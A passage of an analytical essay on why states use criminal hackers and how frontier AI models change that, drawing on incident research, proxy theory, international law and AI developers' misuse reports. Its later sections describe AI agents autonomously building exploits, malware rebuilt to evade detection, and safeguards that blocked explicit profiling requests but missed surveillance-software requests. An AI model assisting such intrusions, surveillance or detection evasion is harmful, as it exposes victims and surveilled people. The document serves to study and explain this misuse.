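Whether Secret Blizzard bought access to Amadey's bots or broke in, the criminals didn't need to know who was using them. A customer had no reason to mention the FSB, and an intruder would have had good reason to stay hidden. In the Yahoo case, Baratov dealt with an FSB officer, even if he didn't know it, but if Secret Blizzard broke in, Amadey's operators had no dealings with it.

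In an earlier operation, Turla used old criminal infections without buying access or relying on active criminals. In September 2022 Google's analysts found that Turla had registered expired internet addresses that Andromeda, a criminal program widespread in the early 2010s, still contacted for instructions. Turla waited for infected computers to connect, reviewed the victims and sent its own malware only to selected ones in Ukraine.

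Secret Blizzard also takes access from other state hackers. Microsoft thinks the group probably used another Russia-based group's backdoor to reach a Ukrainian military device in January 2024, but inferred this from how close together in time the two programs ran. According to Microsoft's *Kazuar anatomy of a nation state botnet* (2026), Secret Blizzard has also targeted Ukrainian systems that Aqua Blizzard, another Russian state group, had already compromised. Microsoft calls this practice unusual but not unique, and less useful against well-defended networks, where the first intruder's activity can expose the second.

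An infected computer may also hold saved logins or API keys for AI services, which criminals already steal. An intelligence service that rented or hijacked such computers could collect these too, without the criminals knowing. This is speculation, as Microsoft did not report any such theft in the Amadey case.

### Incident databases and a shared host

*Hand and Glove* (Bund, 2025), a paper for the German research institute SWP, compares how often hackers attack targets in their own country. It uses the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a database built from public reports. Bund belongs to the consortium that manages the database.

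Only 3.6% of the incidents that EuRepoC traces to Russia hit targets inside Russia. The equivalent share was about 7% for China, 30% for the United States and 50% for EU member states.

We would expect this pattern if Russia tolerates criminals who leave Russians alone. However, Bund doesn't say how many incidents the percentages are based on, and Russian victims of Russian hackers may never appear in the reports that European researchers read. Under-reporting could well explain part of the gap. It can't explain why so much ransomware checks for Russian-language systems and won't run on them, so toleration is still the better explanation for most of the gap. The figures can't show whether the criminals give the state anything in return.

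EuRepoC classifies 29% of its recorded operations as state-linked, well above the espionage shares that the security firms report, probably because journalists and researchers write about hacked ministries more readily than stolen passwords.

*The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus* (Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir, 2026), a paper for the Israeli institute INSS, examines the criminal services behind influence operations, which are covert online campaigns to sway opinion in another country. It divides these services into internet infrastructure such as hosting, financial services such as money laundering, and operational services such as fake accounts and mass messaging. It gives examples of each but no dataset, so it can't show how often these campaigns use such services. It also cites an EU finding that investigators could not attribute 65% of the foreign manipulation they detected.

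The paper's economic argument is more useful. Ordinary criminals keep these suppliers in business, and influence campaigns are only a small part of the demand, so the suppliers would exist even if no state ever bought from them. The same may be true of AI resellers whose customers are mostly students and developers.

Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir cite WorkTitans, a hosting company from which Dutch authorities seized about 800 servers in May 2026. Three Iranian espionage groups, MuddyWater, Agrius and Nimbus Manticore, had all been controlling their malware from its servers. The paper describes the company as a front for a sanctioned Russian-linked business. Investigators could learn from the servers that the three groups used the same host, but they would need other evidence to show that the groups worked together or that the host knew who they were. The paper calls the relationship between states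 and cybercriminals symbiotic, but most of its examples don't support so strong a word, since many of them are purchases.

### Ransomware before elections

If a state influences ransomware groups, their attacks might follow its political calendar. Nershi and Grossman (2022), in *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*, tested this with 4,194 victims named on ransomware groups' sites from May 2019 to May 2022. They judged eight of the 55 groups to be based in Russia, and those eight accounted for 1,910 of the victims.

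The researchers counted the daily attacks in each of the six countries with the most victims (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy). They then used a regression to estimate how many extra attacks a country suffered in the months before a national election, after allowing for differences between countries and for months when attacks were high everywhere.

Russia-based groups made about 0.27 more attacks per day in a country during the month before its election, and about 0.41 more per day over the two or three months before it. For all other groups, the estimates were 0.21 for one month, 0.22 for two and 0.17 for three, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Nershi and Grossman conclude that only the Russia-based groups increased their attacks before elections.

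That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. In the last month the two estimates, 0.27 and 0.21, are nearly the same, and the one for other groups just has a wider margin of error. The contrast is clearer in a second test, which measured only whether a country suffered any attack on a given day. In the last two months before an election, the chance of an attack rose by about ten percentage points for Russia-based groups and by less than three for the others.

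The sample also contains only five elections, two of them six days apart. One was Italy's presidential election, in which members of parliament and regional delegates vote, not the public. More than half of all the victims were in the United States, so the 2020 presidential election probably accounts for much of the result. Anything else that drew ransomware groups to American targets that autumn would look like an election effect. Conti's members, for instance, were planning attacks on American healthcare at the time, and one predicted that "there will be panic".

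Nershi and Grossman looked at the victims to work out why attacks might rise. If the aim were to disrupt voting, government offices should have been hit hardest, but attacks on them rose only slightly. If the aim were to cause chaos, attacks on media, finance, energy and utility companies should have risen, but they fell. The rise was mainly in other industries. They tentatively prefer a third explanation, spillover, in which hackers whom the Russian government hires for election operations reuse the same means of access to make money with ransomware. If they are right, the criminals gained from their work for the state, and the ransomware may have brought the state nothing.

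They also expected Russia-based groups with state support to attack richer companies, and found no sign of it.

Stanford's *New Paper* reports two more findings from a later version of the study. Companies that left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to suffer ransomware attacks in the following months, which may have been retaliation. Total daily attacks fell after the invasion, perhaps because Russia had enlisted ransomware operators for its war, or because Russian and Ukrainian criminals who had worked together were now on opposite sides. It is hard to say what timing would count against state influence if a rise before an election and a fall after an invasion both count as evidence for it.

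### Other explanations for shared traces

State hackers sometimes carry out attacks that look criminal without involving any criminals. Palmer (2026), in *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage*, reports that the security firm NCC Group has warned of state hackers posing as ransomware groups and using malware that anyone can buy.

Contractors also use ransomware. Bund describes a researcher at Sichuan Silence, a Chinese contractor, who attacked 81,000 firewalls in April 2020 through a newly found flaw. When defenders started to repair the damage, he deployed ransomware to cover his tracks. Other contractors may use ransomware to earn extra money before they lose access. Ransomware that follows an espionage intrusion could therefore be a partner's work, an attempt to hide the spying or a contractor's side job.

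A state may also be spying on the criminals. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026) describes China-aligned hackers who targeted Chinese-speaking people in Sri Lanka linked to fraud schemes, probably to support police action against scams. An analyst who found the hackers' malware beside the fraudsters' tools could easily conclude that the two groups were working together.

Some traces are better evidence of cooperation than others. A state's use of a program on sale to everyone shows only that it bought or otherwise obtained a copy. A version that ordinary customers don't have, like DanaBot's espionage version, suggests that somebody adapted the program for a particular client. It also helps to identify criminals who later take part in attacks that serve a state's interests. Google's analysts judge that former Conti members were part of an access broker that turned in early 2022 from ransomware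 to targeted attacks on Ukrainian government bodies and European charities. But they may have chosen those targets out of patriotism, without orders.

Security firms see different attacks depending on whose computers they protect. Google may have failed to confirm the Amadey operation only because Microsoft had a better view of Ukrainian soldiers' laptops. ESET says its public report contains only some of the intelligence available to its paying customers, so outsiders can't count cases from what firms publish. Western firms probably also have few customers in Russian ministries, so they may miss operations that friendly governments run there.

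Victims' computers offer even less evidence about AI, because a script written with a frontier model's help looks much like any other script. The exceptions are programs that use a model while they run. Mandiant mentions PromptFlux and PromptSteal, which query language models to avoid detection, and QuietVault, which used an AI tool on the victim's machine to look for developers' login tokens. Mandiant still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures.

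If a criminal used a frontier model to write a backdoor and sold it to Sandworm, responders could recover the backdoor, trace its server and perhaps identify Sandworm without learning that a model was involved. The company that ran the model would have the prompts, if anyone had kept them.

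## Theories of why states use criminals, and what AI changes

A government with trained hackers of its own may still use criminals, and court files and malware rarely show why. If states mainly want criminals' skill, an AI model that makes that skill easy to get could leave criminals with little to sell. AI changes much less if states mainly want someone else to take the blame. Political scientists were studying why states use criminals well before frontier models existed.

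### Why governments want proxies

Private hackers had the skill before states did. Maurer, in *Cyber Mercenaries*, traces this to the internet's early years, when the US military left the network's development largely to universities, and many of the first known attacks were carried out by private individuals. Most governments saw the internet's military uses only in 2010, after the press revealed Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

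*Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of Maurer's book, lists his four reasons why states use proxies. Some governments struggle to recruit skilled hackers. Proxies let states deny involvement. Hacking through others is cheaper than open conflict and puts fewer soldiers at risk. And a hacker with ties to the government is less likely to attack it.

Cheap hacking skill from AI would weaken the first reason most directly. It could strengthen the last, because a criminal with a frontier model could do more harm if he turned against officials in his own country, so they would have more reason to keep him close.

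### Describing the tie

Maurer counts hackers as proxies if a state knowingly enables their attacks, actively or passively, and he distinguishes three kinds of relationship. In delegation, the state hands over a task and keeps effective control, as the US government does with its contractors. Mannan writes that US Cyber Command requires staff on such contracts to be US citizens with top secret clearance and doesn't let them work remotely. In orchestration, as Lawfare explains, the state gives money and logistical help to a group that already shares its ideology. In sanctioning, which here means permitting rather than punishing, the state ignores what the group does.

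Sanctioning is much the same as toleration, and tasking means delegating a single job. Co-option has no exact equivalent, because an official may protect a criminal, give him orders and supply him with information at once. Orchestration fits patriotic hackers better than ransomware gangs, which want money and usually share little ideology with the state.

Maurer offers these categories as a starting point for research. In *Cyberspace and International Relations*, Maurer (2019) explains that he chose a handful of countries to generate hypotheses, and acknowledges a risk of selection bias. He considered North Korea and Israel but left both out. His work therefore describes the ties well but gives no tested account of when a state prefers one kind of tie to another.

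Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, focused more on whom to hold responsible. He thought analysts suffered from "attribution fixation", the belief that they could not judge who was behind an attack without technical forensics. He instead proposed a scale of government involvement, which runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated", according to *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a TaoSecurity blog post recommending it. The European think tank interface still refers to the scale, placing state-encouraged attacks at level 4 and state-integrated ones at level 10.

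Healey's scale allows a victim to blame a government for ignoring an attack, without evidence that the government ordered it. But the scale measures a government's part in the attack itself. An intelligence service that only bought the stolen files afterwards could rank very low and still gain as much as one that had ordered the theft.

### Privateers and navies

*Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) compares some of today's hackers to privateers, private ships that a government licensed to attack its enemies. Henry III of England offered the first licences in 1243, in return for half the profits. In 1744 George II pardoned prisoners who volunteered as privateers, much as Russian officers kept a wanted hacker out of jail in the Yahoo case.

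Privateers were hard to control. Walter Raleigh went on looting after James I made peace with Spain, and the king had him executed. By the seventeenth century, states that wanted sea power were building professional navies, which could do harder jobs such as blockading ports. Egloff argues that states are now making a similar move in cyberspace. AI could speed this up by giving an intelligence service skilled labour that it would otherwise spend years training.

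Professional navies did not simply replace privateers, though. English privateering declined in the early seventeenth century but revived in the eighteenth, while the navy was growing. France relied on privateers partly because it could not afford a comparable fleet. If cyberspace follows the same pattern, a rich intelligence service with strong models of its own would need criminals less, while a poorer one might keep using them for decades.

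In 1856 the Declaration of Paris abolished privateering among the states that signed it. They agreed that no port could receive privateers, so a captain had to sail home to sell what he had captured, which made the business impractical. Closing the markets where criminals sell exploits and AI access might have a similar effect, although criminals don't need a port to sell stolen files.

The comparison between criminal hackers and privateers is weakest on deniability. Privateers carried a government licence, while criminal hackers are useful to a state partly because they have none. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* proposes that the United States direct and reward private "cyber corsairs" to retaliate against foreign hackers. Openly licensed corsairs would give the government little deniability, so their appeal must be the extra skill and manpower.

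### The problem of control

States that use criminal hackers face what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to do a job that the principal can't fully watch, and the agent has interests of his own. Alexsey Belan, for instance, used Yahoo's data to run a spam business while he was spying for FSB officers. An agent may also take more risks than the principal wants, or become too powerful to control.

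Mannan lists three remedies from Maurer's book: screening agents before hiring them, monitoring their work, and using several so that they compete. Each makes a state's involvement harder to deny, because background checks create files, supervision creates messages, and every additional hacker is another possible witness. The United States accepts an open tie to its contractors in return for control, whereas a service that deals with criminals through a middleman gives up control to keep the tie hidden.

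The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016) summarises two further risks that Borghard and Lonergan describe. In the "Promethean dilemma", a state equips proxies with tools that they could turn against it. Proxies with more extreme aims than the state's could also exceed their orders and start a crisis that nobody in government wanted.

Frontier models change how well a state can control the criminals it uses and how much it knows about what they do. A criminal who rents a model gets his new abilities from a company, so the state can't withhold them if he becomes a threat. He can also attack more targets before an official notices and tells him to stop. If the provider keeps his prompts, it may know more about what he did than the officer who hired him.

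### A rule for choosing a proxy

As a simple rule, when several ways of doing a job would produce equally good results, the state should choose the one with the lowest total of three amounts. These are the cost of the work, the expected damage from exposure (the chance of exposure times the damage it would do) and the expected damage from disobedience.

Suppose an intelligence service wants a manufacturer's email. In this invented example, the job would take 100 units of its own staff's time. There is a one in ten chance of exposure, which would do 300 units of damage through sanctions and expelled diplomats, so the expected damage is 30 units. Disobedience by staff adds 2.

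A criminal would do it for 40. The chance of exposure is twice as high, at 20%, but exposure would cost the government only 75 because it can deny knowing him, so the expected cost of exposure is 15. The risk that he steals for himself, talks or hits the wrong target adds another 30.

Now suppose that a frontier model cuts the cost of the work by 80% for both. The service also gains a third option, which is to have its own staff use an AI account and servers rented from a criminal. The rental adds 2 to the cost of the work. Anyone who traced the operation would find the criminal first, so the expected cost of exposure falls to 10. The criminal might read the staff's prompts or betray them, which puts the cost of disobedience at 7.

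| Who does the work | Work | Exposure | Disobedience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff, no AI | 100 | 30 | 2 | 132 |
| Criminal, no AI | 40 | 15 | 30 | 85 |
| Own staff with AI | 20 | 30 | 2 | 52 |
| Criminal with AI | 8 | 15 | 30 | 53 |
| Own staff with AI, using a criminal's account and servers | 22 | 10 | 7 | 39 |

Without AI, the criminal is clearly cheaper overall. With AI, the service's own staff are cheaper by one unit, because the criminal's price advantage shrinks from 60 units to 12 while the trouble he causes still costs 13. On these numbers, staff are cheaper whenever AI cuts the cost of work by more than about 78%.

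If the criminal can get a strong AI model and the service can't, his cost advantage would grow from 47 units to 79, because the service's own staff would still cost 132 and he would cost only 53.

If better monitoring by AI providers doubled the chance of exposure for everyone using a model, the totals would be 82 for staff under the service's own cover, 68 for the criminal and 49 for staff using the criminal's account. The criminal's total would again be lower than that of staff under the service's own cover, because exposure harms the state more when its own people are involved. Maurer gave a similar warning when governments were trying to deter hackers with tougher penalties. He expected hackers to become stealthier if the penalties made hacking only slightly less worthwhile.

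### Three predictions

If AI makes criminals less necessary to states, intelligence services that lacked skilled staff should begin doing routine jobs themselves, such as breaking into webmail. Security firms would find less criminal malware in state operations, and contractors like i-Soon would lose their smaller government customers. A fall in the price of a hacked mailbox would be weak evidence, because AI also cuts criminals' costs.

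An elite service's use of AI without a criminal's help, as in the operation that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, is also weak evidence, because such a service could probably have managed without criminals before. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) suggests that the prediction might fail for states whose own hackers are already better than their proxies, since those states must be using proxies for some reason other than skill, such as deniability.

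**AI makes each criminal more useful.** If this is right, we would expect officials to start giving harder jobs to less skilled people, and one hacker to be able to deliver what used to take a firm. The best evidence would be messages showing that an officer gave a criminal more ambitious orders after the criminal started using a model. Such messages usually become public through prosecutions, years later. A general rise in AI-assisted crime would not be enough evidence, because criminals could be using their new abilities entirely for themselves.

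**States that once recruited criminals for their skill now want them for access and cover.** An intelligence service would then choose people who have, for example, an account that has passed identity checks or a company with a clean record. It would pay them a monthly fee instead of a price per hacked mailbox. An AI provider might see a state group's usual targets appear in an account opened by a criminal or reseller.

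Even that would be ambiguous, because a Chinese official who uses a transfer station may have no other way to reach Claude. The case that he wanted cover would be stronger if he kept using the transfer station when he could open an account directly, or when an open-weight model would have done the job as well.

More than one of these predictions could be true, and different ones could hold for different intelligence services. The third depends most on the market. If states can run models nearly as good as the frontier ones on their own computers, they have little reason to pay for a criminal's account, although they may keep renting his servers. Judging by theory alone, access and cover seem to be what criminals will be able to sell for longest, because a better model doesn't hide who is using it.

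### When a proxy's act counts as the state's

Cover also has legal value, because international law holds a state responsible for a private hacker's act only in certain circumstances. The UN's International Law Commission set these out in its Articles on State Responsibility, and Hakmeh and colleagues apply four of the articles to cyber proxies. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as the GRU (Article 4), of people whom its law empowers to exercise governmental authority (Article 5), and of people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). It can also become responsible for an act by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own (Article 11).

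For criminals, the question usually depends on Article 8. An officer who orders a particular break-in has given an instruction. Without a specific order, a victim state must show control, and international courts have applied two tests for it. The International Court of Justice required "effective control" in its 1986 ruling on US support for rebels in Nicaragua. Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that funding a group, suggesting targets or tolerating its activities would not be enough by itself. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser standard, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić, but that case concerned organised groups in an armed conflict. Hakmeh and colleagues doubt that a ransomware business like LockBit would meet the conditions of Article 8.

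These tests date from wars in which proxies depended on states for guns and tanks. Hackers can buy their tools ready-made, so some lawyers have proposed a lower threshold. Frontier models probably make the tests fit hackers worse, since a criminal who can rent expert help from a company depends even less on his government.

The four routes from a criminal's AI account to a state would therefore have different legal results. When an intelligence officer uses resold access, the act is the state's under Article 4, whoever's name is on the account. Work that a state commissions is probably attributable to it under Article 8 if someone can prove the order. When a criminal sells malware to an intelligence service, the state is responsible for what its officers do with the malware but probably not for writing it. A theft is hardest to attribute to the state when the service buys the stolen data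 later.

Suppose the ransomware affiliate with the IT-support account sells the engineering company's drawings to an intelligence officer instead of publishing them. Nobody in government instructed, directed or controlled the break-in, so Article 8 doesn't cover it. Article 11 would apply only if the government acknowledged the theft and adopted it as its own, which a service that buys in secret is unlikely to do. The purchase is the officer's act and therefore the state's, but it breaks international law only if it violates one of the state's obligations.

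The earliest known case could fall on either side of this line. Google's analysts write that the KGB employed Markus Hess, while Maurer quotes Healey's account of German hackers who searched American computers and sold what they found to the KGB. Under today's rules, the Soviet Union would probably be responsible for the intrusions if its officers had ordered them, but probably not if they had only bought the results.

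Repeat business is harder to judge. If the officer says he would be glad to see more drawings, he may only be suggesting a target. If he asks for a named manufacturer's email by Friday, he is giving an instruction. A provider's logs could help by showing whether the criminal started targeting the manufacturer before or after the two men spoke.

Besides being attributable to a state, the act must breach international law. Governments have long tolerated each other's spying, at least for national security, and interface quotes a description of it as "implicitly, if begrudgingly" accepted. They disagree about the limits of acceptable spying. In 2015 the United States asked China to arrest hackers who stole commercial secrets. According to Maurer's 2019 work, China responded by arresting people allegedly behind the theft of US government personnel records, which Washington regarded as ordinary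 espionage.

The principle of due diligence can avoid the problem of control. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states agreed that governments should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Most states that have published a position consider this a binding duty, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law. States that accept it expect reasonable efforts, not the prevention of every attack. They disagree on whether the duty applies only when a state knows about the activity or also when it should have known.

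A service that buys stolen files from a criminal in its own country can hardly claim not to know about him. But the duty falls on the state where the criminal operates, so it would not apply to a service that bought from a hacker abroad. It is also unclear whether theft for private profit is an "internationally wrongful act".

Governments have so far made little use of these rules in public. Hakmeh and colleagues found many accusations against states over cyber operations, but none that explicitly alleged a breach of international law. Canada's position is that a state need not publish the basis for an accusation, according to the text reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Prosecutors can charge the hacker without settling these questions, as they did with Karim Baratov.

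## What AI developers' misuse reports show

AI developers can sometimes read prompts that incident responders never see, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish accounts of the misuse they find. Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most useful on hidden beneficiaries because it describes several people who used, or probably used, Claude on behalf of a government.

### How a developer builds a case

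Many investigations start with an automated alert, and some start with a tip. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's tip led it to a campaign of fake grassroots tweets in Kenya.

Investigators can then review the account's details and any conversations the company kept. The conversations are often the most revealing, because people explain their jobs to a chatbot to get better answers. Anthropic found that Iranian propagandists who hid their locations with VPNs and foreign phone numbers repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in chats with Claude. In another case, a user in China mentioned being an information security officer for the state.

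Users may lie or boast to a model, so investigators look for evidence elsewhere. KQ2, a US local news site, reports that OpenAI's staff checked the claims of a Chinese user who had written about faking a dissident's death with a phony obituary and pictures of a gravestone. False rumours of that death had indeed spread online in 2023.

A developer can't see what happens in an operation after the work leaves its service. Anthropic says it can watch people write fake posts for propaganda but needs public sources to find out who read them. The same limit applies to stolen files and malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that people may use different companies' AI models at different points in an operation, so each developer may hold only part of the record.

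Anthropic attaches low, medium or high confidence to some of its judgements but never defines the terms. In US intelligence assessments, confidence usually describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that a judgement is correct. High confidence means good information from several sources, and low confidence means thin or fragmentary information. Anthropic probably means something similar, but a reader can't convert its "medium confidence" into odds, or assume that OpenAI or Google would have used the same word for the same evidence.

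Each confidence label also applies to a specific claim. In one Chinese case, Anthropic has high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor. A reader who remembered only "high confidence" would think the client's identity was much more certain than it is.

Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable and novel, and warns that they aren't typical of misuse. It doesn't publish how many operations it investigated, so readers can't work out what share of misuse serves a state. The nearest thing to a sample is in the biology section, where Anthropic's staff reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

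### Contractors and their government clients

In the clearest case, GTG-50027, a single Claude subscriber built a national phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, the ANSE. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people who misuse AI.) The subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako and used Claude in place of a team of engineers.

The platform, called Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice traffic, recognises speakers who switch SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. An ANSE officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier on its owner written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court-order check switched off by default in the part of the platform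 that writes the dossiers.

Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's design work on Claude. But the client had already installed the platform on its own computers, with a language model running there, so the ban came too late to keep the state from benefiting.

This case fits the fourth route, in which someone makes a tool with a model's help and passes it to the state. ANSE's officers did not need their own Claude accounts, and a provider that checked only the subscriber's name would have found a private consultant. The consultant in Bamako seems to have needed only a subscription, without the offices and staff that i-Soon needed to sell surveillance tools to police forces. But Anthropic does not describe the consultant as a criminal. The consultant was doing paid work for a government that could decide whether the work was legal.

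The requests were mostly for software design, which is harder for a provider to recognise as spying than a request to profile a named person. Anthropic had the same problem with two Iranian security units. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards did not stop many of their requests for surveillance software.

Two Chinese cases also show how investigators infer that a user is working for a client. In GTG-14022, the user ran a daily process that turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles into briefings for officials. The user told Claude to act as a public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity and replaced phrases such as "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities". Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out, or were addressed to particular ministries.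 A private person would have little use for such documents, so Anthropic concluded with medium confidence that the user was a contractor for government clients, probably in state security or the Communist Party's propaganda bodies.

In GTG-14010, somebody used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. The targets were people who might have access to ethnic Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, which China regards as terrorists. The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and had Claude pick out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The user knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The user offered payment for reports on the units.

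Anthropic has only low confidence that this user was a contractor for state security rather than an officer. The user drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance platforms to government bureaus, as a private firm would. But the user also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, and those relatives would be useful as leverage only if China's domestic security services cooperated. If the user was an officer, the state was using the account directly, and the case is ordinary espionage under a false sign-up name.

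OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. The accounts it covers probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Team members posed as Americans online and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which set out their objectives and how they planned to keep their accounts running.

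Work reports appear again in October 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a group of Russian accounts used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to unspecified superiors. A contractor has to show a client the work it paid for, and if he uses a model to write the report, the model's provider can read it too. But these reports don't always name the client.

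Investigators can be unable to identify a contractor's client when the product looks the same whoever pays for it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites took different political sides for different audiences, which suggests that customers with different interests were paying for them. They also published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo that mostly favoured its government. Anthropic could not establish who had commissioned any of this and found no evidence that a government had directed it.

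Claims about clients can also be sales talk. A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones and said they had money from the Ministry of Defence and two state technology funds. Anthropic could not verify this claim. Eight of the group's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who checked only one of those eight would have found nothing wrong.

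Some people working for a state don't know it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", built around a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre hired local researchers who apparently worked in good faith. OpenAI saw signs of a link to Politology, an organisation descended from the Wagner group's propaganda arm, but did not attribute the operation to a particular group. If one of those researchers had held an AI account and been asked about their employer, their honest answer would not have mentioned Russia.

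### The students in Changsha

The case closest to the border between crime and state work is GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The group ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Its AI agents took apart the software of security products, suggested where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested that code on copies of the products in a laboratory. The agents kept notes between sessions and continued working while their operators were away. In a month, one such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed when an attacker first uses them.

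Some of the group's work looks like work for a state. The group scouted the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Thirteen AI agents downloaded material on a schedule, including military doctrine and US military contract notices. Another process summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report, then sent digests to a portal where others could presumably read them.

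The rest looks more like theft or training. The group took students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and kept finished exploits in a private collection. Anthropic says that the hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. Chinese state hackers would not normally break into Chinese retailers. However, Anthropic also reports that the group took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

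Anthropic calls this espionage but names no client and does not say how confident it is that one exists. The students may have worked for a contractor that had government orders. They may instead have collected material in the hope of selling it later, as i-Soon did with some of its stolen data, or wanted something impressive to show an employer. Anthropic has not published evidence that would help decide between these explanations, such as who read the digests, a message about payment or a request for a particular target.

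Whatever the students intended, they had material that could be useful to a state. A dozen untested findings may turn out to be worth little, but even a few working exploits for widely used security products would interest an intelligence service. Peter Williams had to steal exploits from a defence company before he could sell them to a Russian broker, but a group like this one can make its own.

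### Criminals and spies with the same tools

Anthropic describes a set of criminals, GTG-50014, that it suspects are affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for logins that programmers had left in it. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Separately, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

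These criminals also stole records that an intelligence service would want. They accessed an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, which could show who travelled with whom. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, and posted the data on a public website to force a payment.

An intelligence service could have copied the files from that site, as one copied the engineering drawings in the invented ransomware case, but Anthropic does not report that this happened.

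The Russian group GTG-20006, which Anthropic ties to Midnight Blizzard, stole some of the same kinds of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Its other activity shows much more clearly whom it served. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system. It tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, and took over WhatsApp accounts to read conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

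Its AI workflows also monitored whether security products had started detecting its malware, and rebuilt the malware when they did. Microsoft published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, so outsiders can partly check Anthropic's version.

| Case | Who used Claude | Who gained | How sure Anthropic is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50027 | Probably an independent consultant | Mali's intelligence service | Names the service without a qualifier |
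| GTG-14022 | Probably a contractor | Chinese government clients | Medium confidence in a contractor |
| GTG-14010 | Possibly a contractor | Probably Chinese state security | Low confidence in a contractor |
| GTG-10007 | A group that included two students | Unknown | Names no client |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | The criminals, as far as anyone has shown | Suspects the affiliation |
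| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking operators | The Russian state | "Consistent with" reports on Midnight Blizzard |

### Whether skill still points to a state

Anthropic argues that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. It reasons that well-funded state services used to stand out because they could afford many skilled people to scout networks, write tools and process stolen data, but AI models now do much of that work for anyone. In Anthropic's view, the difference between states and criminals is their goals.

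The report's best example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, who used stolen API keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, partly through a previously undocumented flaw in how the website software WordPress reinstalls itself. He or she also built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted movement by name. An investigator who saw only the damage might have guessed that a well-staffed intelligence service was responsible.

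Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on attribution. Suppose that, of every 100 intrusions, states carry out 20 and criminals 80. Before AI, half of the state intrusions and one in forty of the criminal ones are sophisticated, which makes ten from states and two from criminals. An investigator who blamed a state for a sophisticated intrusion would be right 83% of the time. Now suppose that AI raises the sophisticated share to 80% for states and 50% for criminals. There would be 16 sophisticated state intrusions and 40 criminal ones, and the investigator would be right only 29% of the time. Sophistication would then be almost worthless as a clue, since blaming a state without any evidence would be right 20% of the time.

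Nobody has measured the real shares, and the cases support the claim only in part. Anthropic picked them because they were remarkable, so they can show that some criminals now work at this level but not how many. Anthropic also gives no evidence of what the hacktivist could do without a model, and someone who finds a new flaw in WordPress may already have been a good hacker.

Other evidence suggests that AI has mostly made old methods faster. According to CyberScoop, that was the main theme of OpenAI's October 2025 report. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that none of its cases depended on a wholly new technique and that humans still chose the targets. It argues that AI lets a small group do more work, and the speed of the intrusions supports this better than their ingenuity does. One affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

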